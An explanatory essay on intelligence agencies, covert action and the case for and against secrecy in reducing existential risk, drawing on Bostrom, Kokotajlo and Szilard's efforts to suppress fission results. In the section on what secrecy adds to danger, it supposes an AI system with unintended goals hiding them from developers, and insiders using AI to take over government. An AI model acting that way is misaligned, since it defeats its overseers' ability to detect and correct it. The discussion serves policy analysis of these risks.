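# Intelligence agencies and secret government action against existential risk: uses, limits and accountability

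## What do intelligence agencies do, and what counts as secret action?

Intelligence agencies are government bodies that gather information in secret, judge what it means, guard their own country's secrets and sometimes act abroad without admitting it. Their subjects include nuclear weapons, biological weapons and, more recently, advanced AI. A small field of research studies the same technologies as dangers to humanity as a whole. People in that field sometimes ask whether they should report a danger to an intelligence agency, or press a government to act against it in secret.

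Suppose a researcher at a six-person institute that studies risks from biotechnology realises that two published techniques, used together, might let a modest laboratory make a much more dangerous pathogen. She has some reason to believe that a laboratory abroad has realised this too. The institute could publish the finding, which would warn everyone able to build a defence but also alert anyone inclined to misuse it. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The institute could instead tell a regulator, who can inspect laboratories at home but not the one abroad. Or it could tell an intelligence agency, which can investigate abroad in secret but may never tell the institute what came of the warning.

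An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) uses a similar definition, which covers a catastrophe that leaves survivors who cannot rebuild society. This is a high bar. According to the report, even an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia would probably not destroy either population through blast, fire and radiation. The graver threat is the smoke, which in one model of a 4,000-weapon exchange cools the world by about 8°C and stops harvests for four or five years. Natural pandemics seem very unlikely to cause human extinction, since a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less chance to spread, but a designed pathogen might avoid that trade-off. So the six researchers may well not know whether they have found an existential risk, a lesser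 catastrophe or a false alarm. Either way, their organisation is a catastrophic-risk organisation, meaning a research institute, charity, campaign group or expert network that aims to reduce existential or global catastrophic risk.

### The four functions

Intelligence work divides into collection, analysis and warning, counter-intelligence, and covert action. In the United States, 18 organisations share this work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Members of the IC* lists two independent agencies, nine bodies in the Department of Defense and seven in other departments. Britain has three main agencies, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6), the Security Service (MI5) and the signals agency GCHQ, as well as military intelligence and an assessment staff in the Cabinet Office.

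Collection means obtaining information. Clandestine collection means obtaining it in secret, without trying to change events. The Ministry of Defence's *Military Intelligence Services* describes the main kinds: human intelligence comes from people, signals intelligence from communications and other electromagnetic emissions, and imagery from sensors on the ground, at sea, in the air or in space. For example, a satellite might photograph a weapons plant that a foreign government has closed to visitors. The US National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates such satellites, the National Security Agency collects signals, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) manages human sources. In Britain, SIS works mainly through people and GCHQ through signals. An officer who reads news sites or social media for an intelligence purpose is doing open-source intelligence, so an agency may already have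 the institute's own papers on file before it makes contact.

Analysts then assess the material. They compare reports from different sources, judge how reliable they are and warn ministers or presidents of what may happen. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole US intelligence community, assessed the origins of COVID-19. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research provides analysis for diplomats. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee does this work. Its members include the heads of the three agencies, the Chief of Defence Intelligence and officials from policy departments, according to *Twilight of the Joint Intelligence Committee?* The Cabinet Office's *National intelligence machinery* (2010) says the committee presents its assessment of the raw intelligence to ministers.

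The six researchers would most want to reach the analysis and warning function, which is in some disorder in Washington. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* recounts that in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a plan to move core work of the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center into other parts of her office, including the National Intelligence Council. By July 2026 about 20 of the council's own staff had left or lost their posts, and the office as a whole had shrunk from about 2,000 staff to little more than half that, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Senator Tom Cotton and other supporters of the cuts argue that the office had grown bloated. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand urged Jay Clayton, then the nominee for director, to restore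 the biosecurity centre, he declined to commit himself.

Counter-intelligence is the defensive part of intelligence work. It involves finding out what foreign services and other hostile groups are trying to steal or sabotage, and stopping them. The US Department of Energy has nearly 30 intelligence and counter-intelligence offices around the country to protect the scientists and secrets in its laboratories, for example by preventing a foreign agent from copying a weapon design. The Federal Bureau of Investigation has the wider task inside the United States, as MI5 does in Britain. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department has added an AI task force to protect American technology from foreign state-backed actors, criminal organisations and fraudsters, though that is closer to law enforcement. Counter-intelligence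 also matters to the institute, because hostile groups would have reason to steal a file on how to make a dangerous pathogen.

Unlike intelligence agencies' other work, covert action aims to change conditions abroad while hiding the sponsoring government's role. DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a guide for the US Congress, distinguishes covert from clandestine operations by what the government conceals. In a clandestine operation, it conceals the activity itself. In a covert operation, the effects are visible, but the government conceals its responsibility for them. In 1953, for example, the CIA orchestrated the overthrow of Iran's elected government on President Eisenhower's authority. Iranians saw the coup, but the US government kept its role secret.

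The CIA usually carries out US covert action, although the president can assign it to another department and must now authorise each operation in a written decision called a presidential finding. British law is less specific. Section 1 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 empowers the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) to obtain information about people abroad and "to perform other tasks" relating to their actions or intentions, and any covert action must fall under those "other tasks".

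SIS may use these powers only for national security, for the country's economic well-being or against serious crime, and protecting humanity is not a separate purpose. This still leaves room for work on global threats, since a pandemic that threatens everybody threatens Britain, and British military intelligence already employs specialists in biosecurity, chemical weapons and nuclear matters. But the limit does affect what an agency will do with a warning. The Global Priorities Project describes reducing disaster risk as a global public good, in which each nation will tend to underinvest because the benefits go to everyone. An intelligence agency works for one nation, so if the six researchers' discovery looks to officials like both a danger to the world and a possible advantage over a rival, the agency's mandate does not oblige it to weigh the two as the institute would.

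### A ladder of secret action

Secret action is a broader term than covert action. It covers any step that a government hides from the public at the time, from a classified test to an act of sabotage. Much confusion comes from arguing for or against "secrecy" as though all these steps were the same, so it helps to rank them roughly by how directly they can hurt people. No statute contains this ranking, and real cases often span two levels.

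| Rung | What happens | Who is in the dark | Who could come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential briefing | An expert tells officials about a danger in private | The public, and other experts who might correct a mistake | People who would have protected themselves after a public warning; anyone the expert wrongly suspects |
| Classified assessment | Analysts write a judgement that only cleared officials may read | The public, outside scientists, most legislators | People who live with a policy that rests on an error no outsider could catch |
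| Classified testing | Officials test a material, device or AI model and withhold the results | Users, independent researchers, perhaps the maker | Users who rely on something with a hidden flaw; a maker who cannot contest the finding |
| Secret diplomacy | Governments bargain without announcing it | Both publics, both legislatures, allies | Third countries whose interests the negotiators trade away |
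| Interdiction | Officials stop goods, money or people on the way to a dangerous programme | The public, and often the buyer, who may not learn why the delivery failed | Crews and traders; lawful users of the same goods |
| Sabotage | Agents damage a programme's equipment, materials or software | The target, at least at first; the public; most of the sponsor's own government | Workers and neighbours at the site; the sponsor's own citizens, if the target retaliates |

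In the briefing, the assessment and the test, the government withholds knowledge, and any harm comes from what people fail to do as a result. Interdiction and sabotage act directly on someone. Secret diplomacy falls somewhere between, because the other government has agreed to take part but everyone else affected has not. The order of these examples does not reflect how closely officials guard the secret. A classified assessment may have a dozen readers, while a whole crew witnesses an interdiction at sea.

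Even the quieter steps can do harm. If the institute's warning goes into a classified assessment and stays there, a hospital that could have changed its precautions will not change them. Classification is the legal marking that limits information to people with a security clearance and a need to know, which generally means a need within the government's own work. Under the principles in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community*, officials should consider the public interest "to the maximum extent feasible" when they classify, while still protecting intelligence work and the people who do it. Outsiders can't easily see how an official weighs a hospital's interest against a source's safety. Classification also affects AI policy. US Executive Order 14409 defines a covered frontier model as an AI model that officials judge to cross a classified threshold of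 cyber capability, so the public cannot look up the threshold.

The legal categories in the US don't match the rungs of the ladder. Congress excluded intelligence collection, traditional diplomacy, traditional law enforcement and traditional military activity from its definition of covert action, so a secret negotiation or a quiet customs seizure doesn't count. Sabotage may or may not count, depending on who carries it out and how. If the CIA damages a foreign programme and hides the American role, that is covert action and needs a finding. If a military cyber unit does similar damage, it may count as a traditional military activity, because Congress placed clandestine military operations in cyberspace in that category in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Congress did this, DeVine explains, because the Pentagon had found it hard to get approval for such operations while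 their legal status was unclear. The legal label indicates who had to sign off on an operation, but not how much damage it did or to whom.

The secrecy usually does not last either. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, thought it safest to assume that the American role in any covert action would eventually become public. DeVine lists a number that did, from the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 to the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011. People will probably read about any secret action proposed now, including those it harms.

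### Informing, advising and asking for an operation

"Working with the intelligence services" can mean passing on information, giving advice about policy, or asking for an operation. An organisation can approve of one of these without approving of the others.

An organisation that passes on information is making a claim about the world, such as that a technique would work or that a certain laboratory is trying it. Officials can check the claim, and the organisation is accountable for making it honestly and carefully. The government still decides what to do about the danger.

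Advice concerns what the government should do, and most of it needs no secrecy. For example, anyone can read and object to the reasoning in the Global Priorities Project's report, which Finland's foreign ministry funded. Workshops in Oxford and at the ministry in Helsinki produced more than 100 proposals. The project chose three with help from over 50 researchers and policy-makers: rules for research on geoengineering, international planning for severe engineered pandemics, and wider diplomatic support for reducing existential risk.

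In Washington, the line between advising a policymaker and talking to an intelligence chief has recently become less clear. On 4 October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reported that the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and that Trump said it would reach out to public interest groups as well as companies. A charity that sends the force a policy memo is giving ordinary advice, but to a body whose head also runs the intelligence community.

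Asking for an operation is much more serious. The six researchers would be urging officials to stop the foreign laboratory, for example by seizing its supplies or damaging its equipment. They would share responsibility for the decision without knowing details such as who works in the building, what else the government has tried, or how the other state might respond. The government also cannot lawfully grant some requests. US law forbids any covert action meant to influence American "political processes, public opinion, policies, or media", so the government could not lawfully agree to a campaign group's request to secretly turn Americans against a technology, however dangerous it was.

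Information can lead to an operation that nobody outside government asked for. The institute might report the foreign laboratory in the hope of a diplomatic protest, and officials might choose sabotage without telling the institute. Leaving a request for action out of the letter does not prevent this, so an organisation that dislikes the prospect has to consider beforehand what the recipient is able and likely to do. Still, reporting a danger is morally different from advocating a particular remedy, and people who want only to report should be careful not to recommend one.

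Two questions about secret action remain, whether it works and who answers for it, and they need different evidence. The first covers whether agencies notice catastrophic dangers in time, and whether secret operations slow dangerous programmes or merely make them better hidden. The second concerns accountability, the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. For secret government programmes, that is often an oversight committee, a group of legislators cleared to see the programmes and charged with checking them. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, according to its *International Partnerships* (2023). Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, as distinct from making it well. Sabotage that a government had no right to order could still delay a dangerous laboratory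 by several years, and a plan could fail even after a conscientious committee had reviewed it in full and raised no objection.

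## Why would anyone reducing existential risk prefer secrecy to open politics?

Most people who work on existential risk do so openly. They publish papers and lobby legislators, and the Global Priorities Project proposed public declarations, training courses and a United Nations office. Openness is attractive when a danger threatens everybody, because the people at risk can judge the remedy and outsiders can correct mistakes. Anyone who prefers secrecy needs a reason to think openness would make the danger worse.

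People have offered four reasons for preferring secrecy: publication can teach a dangerous method, a target that is warned can hide or speed up its plans, open agreement may come too late, and public alarm can start a race. These reasons support different kinds of secrecy, from keeping a laboratory method out of a journal to hiding the date of an operation. Many of the ideas come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues for secrecy much less often than for surveillance, international governance and a readiness to use force.

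### Publication can teach the method

*Types of information hazards*, a summary of the categories in Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), describes a data hazard as a risk from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already available. The six researchers who worry about combining two published techniques could create all three. Their laboratory notes would be a data hazard, and the suggestion that the techniques fit together would be an idea hazard. Even a vague press release about "worrying" recent work would be an attention hazard, because it would prompt people to look for that work.

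The argument for keeping quiet runs like this:

1. Some people would cause mass harm if they knew how.
2. Publication would give them the method, or tell them where to look for it.
3. Defenders could not use the same publication to build protection in time.
4. So whoever has the finding should keep it from the public.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which is easy to forget. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recommend asking how much a finding would help good and bad actors, then disclosing it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. Rather than stay silent, the institute might, for example, tell vaccine developers privately and publish once the developers have something to offer.

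The "easy nukes" thought experiment in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the purest case for the first two premises. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Fortunately, an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

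In this version of history, Szilard sees at once that nobody else must find out. But few physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. (The real Szilard also asked colleagues to hold back, with partial success.) Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The government can't explain the ban to the public. Physics students who have lost their field try to guess the reason, and some guess correctly. One of them tells a friend to impress him, and another publishes in protest. Bostrom calls a related problem the unilateralist's curse. If enough people can each release something alone, somebody probably will, however unwise it is. In the unlikely event that nobody talks, scientists in other countries still make the discovery for themselves.

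So secrecy fails in the case where it seems most necessary. Bostrom himself describes censorship as a stopgap at best, and the record he gives is poor. US agencies tried to block strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s and failed. Scientists' public argument over whether to withhold certain avian flu results probably drew more attention to those results than quiet publication would have. *Regulating Biotechnology in the Age of Homeland Security* (Reppy, 2003) recounts how the main journals in the field agreed to censor themselves after the anthrax letters of October 2001 in the United States. Such an agreement doesn't stop a frustrated author from putting the paper on a personal website.

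Bostrom points out, however, that if someone completely suppressed a dangerous finding, the public record wouldn't show it. The known cases of suppression therefore overrepresent failures, and nobody can say by how much.

A stopgap may still be worth having. Bostrom notes that even one month's delay could matter if a technology creates some risk every month until defences are ready. But this argument supports only delay, and the value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses the time to build a defence.

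### A warned target can hide or hurry

Suppose a government learns of a dangerous programme abroad and believes that only surprise action can stop it. If the government announces its concern, the people running the programme can move it somewhere harder to find, or finish before anyone can interfere. The government should therefore say nothing until it has acted.

People sometimes keep projects secret because they fear interference. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, recalls that the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared that Congress would cut off the money. Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the leaders of an advanced AI project to hide their progress for similar reasons.

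Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) makes the best-known philosophical case for stopping a programme by force, and that case doesn't depend on surprise. He imagines that a leading laboratory has built an assembler, a machine that can build almost any object atom by atom. Designs for tiny self-copying machines that could destroy the biosphere are already on the internet. A defence against them will take much longer to build than the machines, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom thinks most countries would accept temporary limits and thorough monitoring. The others would first be pressed to join. If all persuasion failed, a powerful state or a coalition should use force or the threat of it, even against a country that had attacked nobody. The force should be no greater than necessary, and he suggests it might be right to compensate the country's people,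 many of whom would bear no blame.

This is a last resort, and in Bostrom's example inaction would very probably end in catastrophe. Real officials would seldom be so sure. But because diplomacy comes first, a government that has been pressed for months to sign an agreement already knows that others want to stop it. Bostrom also wants the public to think about such cases beforehand, because without some public support, democracies will find it hard to act before a disaster shows them what is at stake.

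A policy can be public even when the operations that carry it out are secret. A government could announce that it will use force against anyone who builds a certain kind of weapon, debate that policy in its legislature, and withhold only the date and method. The risk that a target will hide or hurry is a reason to keep those details secret, usually only for a short time.

The premise that surprise is the only way to stop the work also needs checking in each case. The laboratory that worries the institute might belong to a careless rival or a weapons programme, but its scientists might just not have noticed the danger. In that case a warning could be enough to stop the work.

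### Open agreement may come too late

This argument is about speed:

1. A new technology might make catastrophe very likely unless governments stop people from misusing it.
2. The time between the first clear sign of danger and the catastrophe might be very short.
3. International agreement can take decades, and one unwilling country can hold it up.
4. So somebody should be ready to act without waiting for agreement.

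Bostrom defends something close to the first three premises in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than good policy.

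Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes. The world also has no dependable way to solve problems that need cooperation between states, especially when national security is involved. Finally, people's motives vary widely, so many actors pursue their own interests and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is far worse than the two world wars but well short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true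 even if no existential risk followed from it.

Easy nukes are one kind of black ball, where the danger is that destruction becomes too easy. Bostrom describes others where the danger comes from bad incentives. For example, if a country could find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, each side would have a reason to strike first. Spying on citizens would do little to prevent that. States would need some authority that could make and enforce an agreement between them.

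He therefore concludes that a general defence would need both much stronger global governance and what he calls preventive policing, in which a state watches people closely enough to stop almost anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. His example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to review. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

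Bostrom acknowledges that his evidence on timing is mixed. Everybody knew about the nuclear danger during the Cold War, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, while governments spent well over ten trillion dollars on the weapons. Governments did deal successfully with ozone depletion, through the Montreal Protocol. The worry is that some dangers won't allow even a few years to respond. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale.

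Even if all this is right, it doesn't justify secrecy, because a government can act quickly and alone in full public view. Bostrom gives a reason for secrecy only in a special case, where an information hazard prevents officials from explaining the danger widely and they may be unable to build agreement before it is too late. His main remedies would be public. Everyone would notice having to wear a camera around their neck, and he expects such a system to take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support. If anything, that is a reason to start the public argument early.

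Bostrom's argument is also more qualified than his reputation for liking surveillance might suggest. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but says other considerations may outweigh it. He admits that a surveillance system kept on standby could make oppression more likely, and suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use it. In 2002 he favoured surveillance that also let citizens watch the agencies watching them.

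One part of the 2019 paper leaves room for secret or high-handed action. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough in theory for one superpower to be so dominant that it could impose a solution on everybody else in an emergency, though he does not claim that this would be legitimate. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Before ordering anything, an official would need to know whether a particular laboratory had found a black ball, and could not learn that from either Bostrom's hypothesis or Hanson's doubt.

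### Public alarm can start a race

A public warning about a powerful technology also advertises it. Rivals who had paid it little attention may decide that they need it first, and people in a hurry take fewer precautions. On this view, someone who sees the danger early should tell a few trustworthy people rather than announce it. Bostrom mentions a version of this problem for AI, in which competition forces the leading developer to choose between releasing a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

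Kokotajlo used to find the case for secrecy persuasive because he thought that if companies announced milestones on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, rivals would race harder and somebody careless would win. By 2025 he had changed his mind, because he thought the rivals were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expected the Chinese government to find out whatever was kept from the American public. He points out that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

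One of his readers doubted that American companies spy on each other as effectively as Soviet agents spied on the bomb project. If they don't, publishing detailed results could show competitors which research is worth copying and help them raise money. Another reader answered that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is going on already, while the public can dismiss it as hype because it lacks credible sources. The argument depends heavily on how much disclosure would speed up a rival, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

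Secrecy can also start a race without public involvement. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt privately, and the US government went on to build the bomb. Bostrom imagines that the project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. They could not have known how far Germany had got, and such uncertainty makes it tempting to assume the worst.

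### What secrecy adds to the danger

Kokotajlo argues that secrecy can itself be a source of danger. He guessed in 2025 that frontier AI companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it, and he predicted that they would conceal AGI for longer while using it to speed up their own research. During that time, perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outsiders because any of them might leak.

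Developers can find and fix an ordinary fault in an AI system, but a system that has acquired goals they did not intend might try to stop them from noticing. If they have already given it wide access to their computers, Kokotajlo argues, one such failure could be catastrophic. More critics would have a better chance of catching the problem beforehand.

*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a report from the US National Academies, quotes a 1982 study which held that free communication lets other scientists test new findings and confirm or debunk them. Scientists working in secret on nuclear weapons got one important prediction right and another wrong. When the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility of igniting the atmosphere in 1942, his colleagues on the bomb project correctly calculated that it would not happen. In 1954 American scientists preparing a secret test called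 Castle Bravo predicted a yield of six megatons (range four to eight), wrongly assuming that one form of lithium in the device would contribute nothing. The explosion reached 15 megatons, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Secrecy gave outside physicists no chance to look for the error, though they might have missed it too.

Secrecy also keeps safety knowledge from people who will need it. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. If one country ran a large scheme and suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise very quickly. The danger would be smaller if many countries knew how to take over. The project also worries that people might blame the scheme for natural bad weather. A government that had started in secret would find this accusation especially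 hard to answer, because its neighbours would have little reason to believe what it said about the programme.

Kokotajlo's last concern is that even if the AI system works as intended, the few people who control it could use it to take over the government or, more modestly, to avoid being held responsible for earlier recklessness. One reader replied that openness wouldn't change this much, since whoever chooses the system's goals has the power anyway, and a government that learned of the system could seize it. That seems a fair objection to the hope that publicity alone would spread power, but a weaker one to Kokotajlo's claim that the extreme outcomes become less likely when more of society knows what is happening. Other readers doubt that such a secret could last. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* expected so much competition that one isolated project was unlikely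 to leap far ahead of everyone else.

Kokotajlo would have AI companies report their best internal results, publish their reasons for thinking their systems are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. He does not want them to publish everything, and would keep the model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained AI system, away from terrorists. He guesses that the proposal would bring between ten and a thousand times more brainpower to the safety problem. He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and says he is not confident in the proposal.

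### When the arguments hold

The case for withholding a method is good while few people know it and defenders gain little from learning it. The case weakens each time someone else discovers the method. Even if the laboratory abroad already has it, though, the institute's silence may still keep it from many others. The argument applies poorly to AI capabilities if Kokotajlo is right that rival governments find out about them anyway. It applies better to model weights, because knowing that a system exists doesn't give anyone a copy.

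The case for secrecy also depends on how many actors could cause the harm. If only three laboratories in the world can build something, a government may be able to watch all of them, and private talks might prevent a race that a public announcement would start. In the easy nukes case, almost anyone could build a bomb, so a government has no small group to negotiate with and no single site to raid. Secrecy is also harder when many countries must take part in the remedy, because they need to know the plan. The Global Priorities Project notes that one powerful country might deflect an asteroid, while preventing nuclear war needs most or all countries to cooperate.

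Keeping an operation secret makes sense only when publicity would make it fail. Someone who expects inspectors may move the equipment, so officials have a reason not to announce the visit. Vaccines, treaties and laboratory safety rules need publicity, because people have to know about them to use or obey them. The same danger can require both secrecy and openness. The six researchers could keep their technique for making the pathogen secret and still campaign openly for stricter checks on who buys synthetic DNA, one of the measures Bostrom suggests.

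## What happened when scientists took a danger to government in secret?

Leo Szilard feared that a hostile government would build an atomic bomb first, a different danger from the easy nukes Bostrom imagines. He tried to stop physicists from publishing results that would help such a government and to interest a friendly government in the danger. By 1940 he had partly succeeded at both. In 1945 he wanted to object to how the US government planned to use the bomb, but he could not get a petition to the president.

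### Asking physicists not to publish

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron hits an atom and makes it release more neutrons, which hit other atoms, and so on. Szilard had this idea in London in 1933, when nobody knew of an atom that would behave this way. He applied for a patent in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), sees this as an attempt to control how others used the work. Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. Alex Wellerstein, another historian, told her in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard mainly wanted the authorities to notice the idea and pay for research. According to *New report* (2015), MIRI's summary of her conclusions, the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

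Officials had some reason to be unimpressed. Wellerstein points out that no experiment supported the reactions Szilard proposed, and that Szilard looked like a crank in 1934. By December 1938 Szilard had given up too, and he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard about fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and changed his mind.

If fission released enough neutrons, a chain reaction was possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, to keep quiet about this. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought the possibility remote, by which he meant about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing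 down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was likely to have the same idea. He promised to cable if the physicists in New York agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. After a long argument, Fermi had agreed to hold their papers back because most of the others wanted to.

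At the end of March, Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

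Joliot-Curie refused, and Weart gives several reasons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and a mistaken American press release had convinced them that the main result was already out.

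On 22 April Joliot-Curie's team published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. Weart thinks the secrecy scheme very nearly succeeded. That may overstate how close it came, since Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. Even if Joliot-Curie had kept quiet, somebody else would probably have raised the alarm in Germany before long.

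Columbia decided to publish partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the results, and concluded that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard had told the physicist in confidence, and the physicist had told no one except Rabi, who already knew.

### The graphite result

Szilard had more success with secrecy the following year. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940, Fermi's measurements showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked him not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the head of their department, took Szilard's side, and the result stayed secret.

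German physicists later measured graphite incorrectly and gave up on it. They relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart argues that if Fermi had published, the Germans might have corrected their mistake, and the course of the war might conceivably have changed.

Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate account of graphite in a leading American journal in 1940 and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. According to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, whose conclusions nobody had separately vetted, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, which made them a reasonable bet. They may have made little difference in the end, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

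Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper that pointed towards plutonium, an easier route to a bomb. But in June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a closely related discovery because they had not seen its relevance to bombs. Other scientists protested, and the physicist Gregory Breit soon had a committee screening American papers on fission before publication, without government involvement.

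According to Ord, the silence also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed in 1940 that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 Szilard began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He went to see Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, and they planned to warn the Belgian government. Then Alexander Sachs, an economist with connections in the White House, advised Szilard to go straight to President Roosevelt. Szilard drafted a letter, dated 2 August 1939, and Einstein signed it. Sachs agreed to deliver it but did not see Roosevelt until October.

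Roosevelt appointed a small committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, an army officer said that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Eugene Wigner, a physicist who had helped with the letter, politely replied that in that case the army's budget might need another look. The officer agreed to the money, and the committee promised $6,000, mostly for graphite.

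Months of silence followed. Szilard recalled that between June 1939 and spring 1940 nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium. In February 1940 he wrote a paper on how to build a reactor, and Einstein let the White House know that it would be published unless somebody delayed it. Szilard, who had begged other physicists not to publish, was now using the threat of publication to get a meeting. The threat was partly a bluff, because he had already asked the journal to delay the paper, but the committee met again.

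The government soon came to see the scientists who had alerted it as a security problem. In June 1940 Briggs dissolved a technical group that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner. He feared that if the work failed, Congress would ask why the government had taken expensive advice from foreigners or new citizens. Wigner replied that he would work on anything related to defence except uranium. In August, as The New York Review of Books recounts, an army intelligence officer reported that Fermi was "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard "very pro-German", and recommended neither for secret work. Both men had fled fascist governments. Columbia nevertheless put Szilard on its payroll that November under a government contract.

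Accounts differ on how much Einstein's letter achieved. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the familiar one, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein instead credits a 1941 British report, which concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. Briggs did not share the report with his colleagues. A British emissary came to find out why nobody had answered, and persuaded several leading American scientists, including Vannevar Bush, who ran defence research and could push the programme forward. The programme became an effort to produce bombs only in late 1942. Wellerstein suspects that without Einstein's letter, some other part of the government would have taken up fission at about the same time.

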